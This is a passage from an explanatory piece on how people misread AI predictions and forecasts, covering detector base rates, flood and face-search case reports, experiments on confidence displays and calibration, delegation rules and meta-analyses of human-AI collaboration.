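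The chance that an AI-text detector's flag is right depends on the base rate, which here is the share of essays that contain AI text. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin's figures implied that its detector wrongly flagged about one in 100 human-written documents. If it also catches 80% of essays with AI text, about 90% of its flags are right when 100 of 1,000 essays contain such text, but fewer than half are right when only 10 do.

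Turnitin's report now shows an asterisk instead of a score between 1% and 19%. These scores are among the most open to misreading because false positives are more common at low percentages. The company also tells teachers not to punish a student because of the score alone, and to weigh it against what they know of the student and the student's work.

A teacher's suspicion and the detector's result may rest partly on the same evidence, such as unusually smooth and even prose. The teacher would learn more from reading earlier drafts or asking the student to explain the argument.

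### What case reports can establish

A well-documented case shows that a misreading can happen outside an experiment, and can reveal how it develops. In Grand Forks and Jacksonville Beach, people dropped the qualifications from a number as they passed it on. In Grand Forks, the weather service left out the condition about normal precipitation, and a newspaper added the word "maximum". In Jacksonville Beach, the face search result was reduced to a single name and a percentage in an email, and then in a warrant. Experiments that show participants a model's output directly cannot detect this kind of loss.

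Documented cases can't show how common a misreading is, because people investigate disasters far more often than uneventful days. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* reports that the 1997 crests at all the other forecast points on the Red River came within one or two feet of the outlook. People in those towns may have misread their forecasts just as badly, but they had less reason to find out.

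The ACLU counts 15 wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. That share is not the failure rate of lineups after a face search, because a case enters the list only if police arrested an innocent person and the public found out. Calculating an error rate would require counts that the list leaves out, of searches that led to the right person, false matches that an officer rejected after checking an alibi, and wrongful arrests that never became public.

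Hindsight also affects what people report. Ten years after the flood, the mayor of East Grand Forks, Lynn Stauss, said residents would have been better prepared if the forecast had been more precise or had stressed its uncertainty, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). He may be right, but neither he nor the residents can know what they would have done. The Floridians who said they would have fled if Charley had seemed to be coming straight at them also knew by then where it had gone. Documents written before the outcome was known, such as the newspaper report of a "maximum 49-foot crest" and the warrant application citing a "93% match", are better evidence.

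Knowing the outcome can also make a reasonable decision look foolish. If the Red River had crested at 51 feet and the levees had held, preparing for 52 would have seemed prudent, even though officials would have read the forecast the same way. To find out how often people misread such forecasts and how much harm it does, researchers would have to ask people what a forecast means before the river rises, then follow both the towns that flood and those that stay dry.

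## Remedies that have been tested

Each remedy addresses a particular failure. A printed range might have helped the officials in Grand Forks, but it would not help a radiologist who counts the same shadow twice. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, as when someone who double counts learns to give the model more weight. And a display can help people understand a number without improving their decisions.

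### Misread numbers

Natural frequencies replace percentages with counts of cases. For the alarm that catches 90% of ill patients, a screen could show that the alarm flags 116 of 1,000 patients like this one, and that 18 of those 116 are ill. The reader doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule, because the counts already include the base rate. The counts also specify the reference group, as the psychiatrist's reworded warning about the antidepressant did. Since the 1990s, psychologists have found that more people solve such problems with counts than with percentages, although many still get them wrong.

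Presenting a prediction as a count doesn't show readers how to combine it with what they already know. When the radiologist's own estimate was 70% and the model gave 30%, a screen could have correctly shown that 30 of every 100 patients with this output have pneumonia. But the radiologist needed to know how many patients with both this output and an X-ray that looks this bad have pneumonia, which was 14 of 26.

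Giving a range with an estimate avoids false precision. Earlier floods suggested a forecast error of about 5 feet at Grand Forks, so the weather service could have forecast a crest of 49 feet, with a 90% chance of it falling between about 41 and 57. Officials preparing for 52 feet would have seen how much of the range lay above their levees. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they had an interval as well as an estimate.

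Ranges can also mislead, as when many Floridians mistook the edge of the hurricane cone for the limit of the danger. For a yes-or-no event such as pneumonia, the probability already shows how uncertain the event is, so a range of 60% to 80% shows doubt about the model's estimate. Someone who has to decide at once should act on about 70% with or without the range. The range matters more if there is time for another test.

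### Unknown weak spots

Knowing that a model is right 80% of the time doesn't tell people which of its answers are wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find the errors more easily when the screen shows where the model tends to fail. They asked 272 Americans to use facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person in California earned more than $80,000. One group worked without AI. The other four saw a model's answer, either alone or with information about how far to trust it.

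For one of these groups, the researchers trained a second model to predict whether the first would be right. It was a decision tree, which uses a series of simple questions to sort people into sets of similar cases. For each person, the screen showed the first model's accuracy on that person's set, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

In the table, the last three columns compare the odds that people followed the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its answer:

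| What people saw | Right answers out of 40 | AI right | AI wrong, with a reassuring figure | AI wrong, with a cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 | – | – | – |
| Its answer | 31.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 31.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and confidence | 33.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 32.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong and looked unsure, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong and looked sure. The AI alone would have got 32 of 40 right, so the group that saw its confidence beat it by one answer, a small case of complementarity.

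The accuracy figure for similar people did no better than ordinary confidence, and the small differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The decision tree was a weak guide, since it predicted correctly only 66% of the time whether the first model would be right. The researchers also chose the AI's eight errors so that the figures gave a warning on four and false reassurance on the other four. If a model usually reports high confidence when it is wrong, the same display could do harm.

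*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people relied on an AI more sensibly when they saw its confidence, while detailed reasoning did not immediately change how much they relied on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, the AI's confidence hardly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

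### Too little weight on the model

Many people give a good model too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to offset this by making an AI look more confident than it was. Suppose two answers to a question are equally likely at first, and the AI then gives one a 70% probability. A reader who gives this evidence half its proper weight (b = 0.5) will put the probability at about 60%. If the AI shows 84% instead, the same reader will reach about 70%, because the exaggeration cancels the underweighting.

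The researchers first recorded how people respond to advice in four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Between 49 and 79 people did each task. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated.

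From these records the researchers trained a program to predict how people would react to any piece of advice. They then used it to look for the exaggeration that would lead to the most correct final answers, using this formula for the answer the AI favours:

displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, the screen shows 80% when the AI's figure is 60% and 96% when it is 90%, but the AI's answer stays the same.

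Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports a trial in which about half of the participants saw exaggerated versions of the AI's percentages. They were more accurate than those who saw the real ones, by about 2 percentage points in one task and up to 6 in another. Participants in Britain showed the same effect. People often changed their answers when the AI displayed 80% or 90%, but tended to ignore it at 60% or 70%.

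One objection is that the screen shows a false probability. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the display can mislead people, and describe their method as unsuitable for practical use. It could cause harm when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, if a patient's real figure is 60% but the screen shows 80%, a doctor who treats patients above 75% would treat that patient by mistake.

The benefit also depends on the AI being better than the people it advises, and on their main error being that they give it too little weight. For the radiologist who also double counted the shadow, a display exaggerated enough to offset the low weight would push the estimate much too high.

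Exaggerated confidence figures may also lead people to misjudge their own accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers drifts toward the confidence an AI displays. Someone who is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure is already overconfident. Working with an AI that displays 90% confidence would make this person more overconfident, while working with one that displays 60% would bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

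Software could get much the same benefit without showing people a false number by combining the AI's real figure with the person's first answer, giving each its proper weight.

### Evidence that overlaps

People who know things the AI does not can find it hard to make good use of even a perfectly calibrated figure. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers a reasonable doctor who would treat a patient when the AI shows 50%. The doctor would also treat if the AI showed 80% and their own opinion were the same, or if the AI still showed 50% and they felt surer themselves. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that deciding this way can rule out the best decisions.

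Their proof contains a small example. With invented numbers, it might involve 600 patients, and each cell shows how many of 100 patients are ill:

| Doctor's own view | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness unlikely | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Illness possible | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| Illness likely | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is calibrated, because 120 of the 300 patients in the first column are ill (40%), as are 100 of the 200 in the second (50%) and 80 of the 100 in the third (80%). The doctor's views are also in the right order, because 20% of the patients whose illness the doctor thinks unlikely are ill, compared with 50% of those whose illness the doctor thinks possible and 60% of those whose illness the doctor thinks likely.

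But when the AI shows 50%, patients the doctor thinks are likely to be ill are ill less often than those the doctor thinks are possibly ill. If treatment is right for anyone with more than a 50% chance of illness, the best rule is to treat only the three groups in which 80 are ill, which is the right decision for 480 patients. A reasonable doctor can't follow this rule, because when the AI shows 50%, it means treating patients whose illness seems possible but not those whose illness seems likely. Such a doctor can be right for at most 420 patients. The AI alone and the doctor alone would each be right for 360.

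A condition called human alignment prevents this. It requires that the event not become less common when either the AI's figure or the person's own confidence rises and the other does not fall. The table breaks this condition twice, once down the middle column and once along the bottom row from 40% to 50%.

To meet the condition, developers can calibrate the AI's figure separately for each level of the person's confidence. The doctor would first enter "possible" or "likely". Where the old screen showed 50%, the new one would show 80% after "possible" and 20% after "likely". These figures are true frequencies, unlike Vodrahalli's exaggerated ones.

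This display accounts for the doctor's own opinion, which people find hard to do themselves, by giving the chance of illness among patients about whom the doctor feels the same way. But two doctors with different opinions would see different figures for the same patient, which could look like a fault. A doctor who adjusted the figure for their own opinion would count that opinion twice. Developers would also need to know what happened to enough past patients at every level of confidence.

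Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on 15,063 judgements from data that Vodrahalli and others had collected in the same four tasks. In all four, people ranked cases better with the AI than without it, as measured by AUC. With its help, they beat the AI alone only at recognizing cities, the task with the best alignment. Four tasks are too few to show that alignment was the reason, and the researchers urge caution about their conclusions.

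Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers biased the selection of cards shown. If a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, the selection tended to include too many black cards, and if it had fewer, too many red ones. Participants therefore tended to feel less sure of red when red was more likely, which made alignment poor.

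Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups had also seen different cards, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's figure. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its members saw cards selected in the same misleading way, but with figures recalibrated for their confidence. They ended with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often than the group with the original figures, and even this gain was uncertain for participants whose first guess had been wrong. The recalibration used only four levels of confidence and reduced the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12. A finer recalibration with more data might help more.

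### Confidence figures that mislead

People may learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI when developers can't fix it. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants watched moving colored dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, with a confidence figure, and judged whether the AI was right. Each participant did this 50 times and found out immediately after each judgement whether it was correct. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants couldn't judge from the dots and had to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

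The AI was right half of the time. Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four patterns:

| Pattern | When the AI was probably right | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

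Someone who knew the pattern could have reached about 97%. People learned to allow for an overconfident or underconfident AI almost as well as they learned to use a standard one. With the reversed pattern, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Fewer than 15% failed with each of the other patterns.

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence into the accuracy a participant expects:

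log-odds of expected accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

After each trial, the participant adjusts both baseline trust and sensitivity according to how wrong the expectation was. People started with too much trust, expecting an AI that stated 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, they mainly lowered their baseline trust. To learn the reversed pattern, they needed a negative sensitivity, which meant expecting lower accuracy when the AI stated higher confidence. People who failed to learn it ended with a sensitivity near zero, so the AI's stated confidence no longer had much effect on how accurate they expected it to be.

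These results point to another problem with exaggerated confidence. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. Vodrahalli's participants never learned which answers were right, but people who use an exaggerated display at work and see the outcomes would probably learn to discount it, and the benefit would shrink.

Feedback at work is seldom as fast or complete as it was in this experiment. A hotline worker may wait two years to learn whether a child entered foster care, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The participants also had no evidence of their own, so the experiment can't show whether feedback teaches people to allow for overlap between the model's evidence and their own. Allowing for overlap is harder to learn, because the meaning of an output then depends on what the person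 has seen. The radiologists still double counted evidence, even though they had viewed the model's output for 50 example patients before they began.

Some people need feedback about their own ability more than about the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which people who overrated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. It also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that people whose self-confidence was better calibrated relied on AI more rationally and performed better with it. The fact-checkers who overrode a model at 95% also overrated their own ability and rejected advice they should have accepted.

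### Too little thought

People who see an AI's answer immediately may not examine the case properly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that fact-checkers put in less effort when an AI was confident. A simple safeguard is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. They then have to look at the evidence, and the AI's answer can't anchor their first judgement.

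But people can become attached to their first answer, as confident participants did in the puzzles that Cohen and colleagues set. All of Vodrahalli's participants answered first too, and in the initial round, with real confidence figures, they made too little use of advice that was right about 80% of the time:

| Task | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Share of answers people changed |
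|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 35% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

In every task they would have done better by copying the advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the order. The procedure also takes time. Radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on each patient. At that rate, 1,000 first judgements would take about 47 hours, and many of those judgements would be on cases in which the model is almost never wrong.

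A more demanding approach is to have people work through the AI's reasoning. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used models that first identify features a person can understand and then base their answer on them. A model for skin disease, for example, detects plaques, scales and other features before it predicts whether a growth is malignant. People could correct each feature with a slider and see whether the model's answer changed.

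Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model's advice. Some of the players had a deliberately inaccurate model. It was trained partly on aces and sevens with a different design, so it could misread the cards in the game. Players could see the real cards and correct the mistake.

People who saw the features agreed with the model more, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and some came to trust the model when they should not have. Only seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, as did only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had them. About 65% of the players' corrections were to the inaccurate model, so those who used the sliders may have noticed some of its mistakes. Requiring everyone in a hospital to check each feature would add time to every case, and the people who checked voluntarily did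 not become clearly more accurate.

### Dividing the cases

If people combine evidence badly, an organization can delegate each case to the person alone, the model alone, or the person with the model's output. The radiology researchers used their experiment's results to calculate the best delegation rule for patches in the lungs. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

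The best rule depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. If it costs $100, a radiologist's time pays for itself only if it prevents at least one missed diagnosis, or two false alarms, per ten patients, so the model should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, preventing one per 1,000 patients is enough.

When errors are very costly, radiologists should see 51% of the patients, most of them without the model's prediction, and the model should decide the rest. This rule would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every X-ray alone, and would save $4.90 of their time per patient. When the predicted probability was very low, the prediction helped radiologists, but the model did even better on its own. In uncertain cases, radiologists did worse with the prediction, and were more accurate than the model when they worked alone.

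In the same calculation for radiologists who followed Bayes' rule, many more patients would go to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction if a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the model would decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases a radiologist would reach the same decision and only add to the cost.

For fact-checkers, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also recommend letting the AI decide the claims it is confident about. They would send uncertain claims to people along with the AI's prediction, though they found that showing the prediction added negligible benefit. Their method needs no theory of how people reason. The researchers measure how accurate people are with the AI's help at each level of its output, according to the experiment's registry entry, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

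Suppose an AI is sure about 600 of 1,000 claims and right on 95% of them, but right on only 60% of the other 400. People who see its prediction are right on 90% of the first group and 71% of the second. Without the prediction, they are right on 70% of the second. These invented figures are enough to compare several rules:

| Rule | Right when AI is sure | Right when AI is unsure | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
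| AI decides everything | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| People with the prediction decide everything | 540 | 284 | 824 |
| AI decides if sure, people alone if not | 570 | 280 | 850 |
| AI decides if sure, people with the prediction if not | 570 | 284 | 854 |

Most of the gain comes from automating decisions on claims where the AI's confidence is high. Showing people the AI's predictions for the other claims adds only four correct answers. In a 2024 amendment to their plan, the researchers set out a second round with 2,000 participants to test particular rules. The method accurately predicted the performance of rules it had not been fitted to.

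The two studies' findings conflict on whether to show people a prediction when the model is unsure. One possible reason is that the radiologists and their model used the same image, so an uncertain prediction led the radiologists to count the same evidence twice, whereas a fact-checker may know or find things that the AI has not used.

Delegation may be harder in a hospital than in these calculations. The radiology team considered one finding at a time, but having the model rule out pneumonia saves little time if a radiologist must still check the same X-ray for a broken rib. People may also change how they work when they receive only the difficult cases.

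### Faults in the data

Both delegation rules give the model the cases about which it is most confident, and a fault can make it confidently wrong. When the Allegheny tool read some of a family's records as zero, it could give a child in danger a low score. Hotline workers still investigated many of these families, but under a rule that automated low scores, nobody would have looked at them. The same problem arises in Meehl's broken-leg example. The formula gives a 90% probability that the person will go to the cinema, so the rule would leave the case to the formula, and nobody would notice that the person's leg is in a cast.

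Having people judge every confident case can also add more errors than it corrects. In the example with 1,000 claims, people are right on 90% of the claims the AI is sure about, and the AI is right on 95%. Suppose that a fault makes the AI wrong on some of these claims, and that people get 60% of the faulty ones right. People would then do better than the AI only if the fault affected more than about 8% of the confident claims.

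A safeguard that takes less work is to have people judge a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the AI's answer. If a fault affected 10% of the cases, and reviewers caught 60% of the faulty cases they saw, they would have a 79% chance of catching at least one in a sample of 25. They would also disagree with some correct answers, so someone would have to investigate each disagreement to find the fault. Reviewers also need enough practice to recognize mistakes, which is hard to keep up if the model handles most of the work.

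### Pooled results

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes one example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI made people much more accurate, but they would have been right more often if they had let it decide.

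Results varied widely around the average. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarizes the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone, but did better when people created something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When Vaccaro and her colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, they found no clear gain or loss.

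The same three researchers have since produced a version that updates itself. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers. The run of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It leaves out simple predictive models, so it has little to do with risk scores such as Allegheny's. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

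| Comparison | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that experiments finding little or no gain went unpublished and that 0.53 is too high.

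The loss in the second row is less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a measurement of the AI working alone. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in a small experiment, and the analysis then compares the combination with that higher score.

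The AI agents may also have made errors. A second AI from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two, when each handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for delegation, though delegation divides up whole cases rather than parts of one task. Experiments that included explanations also showed larger gains over people alone. Neither result shows cause and effect, because the experiments may have differed in other ways, such as using better models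 or easier tasks.

Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Most of the trials of displays and feedback described above recruited people online and paid them small amounts to do tasks they had never done before. Professionals might gain more from the same remedies, or, like the radiologists, they might have habits that a short trial can't change.
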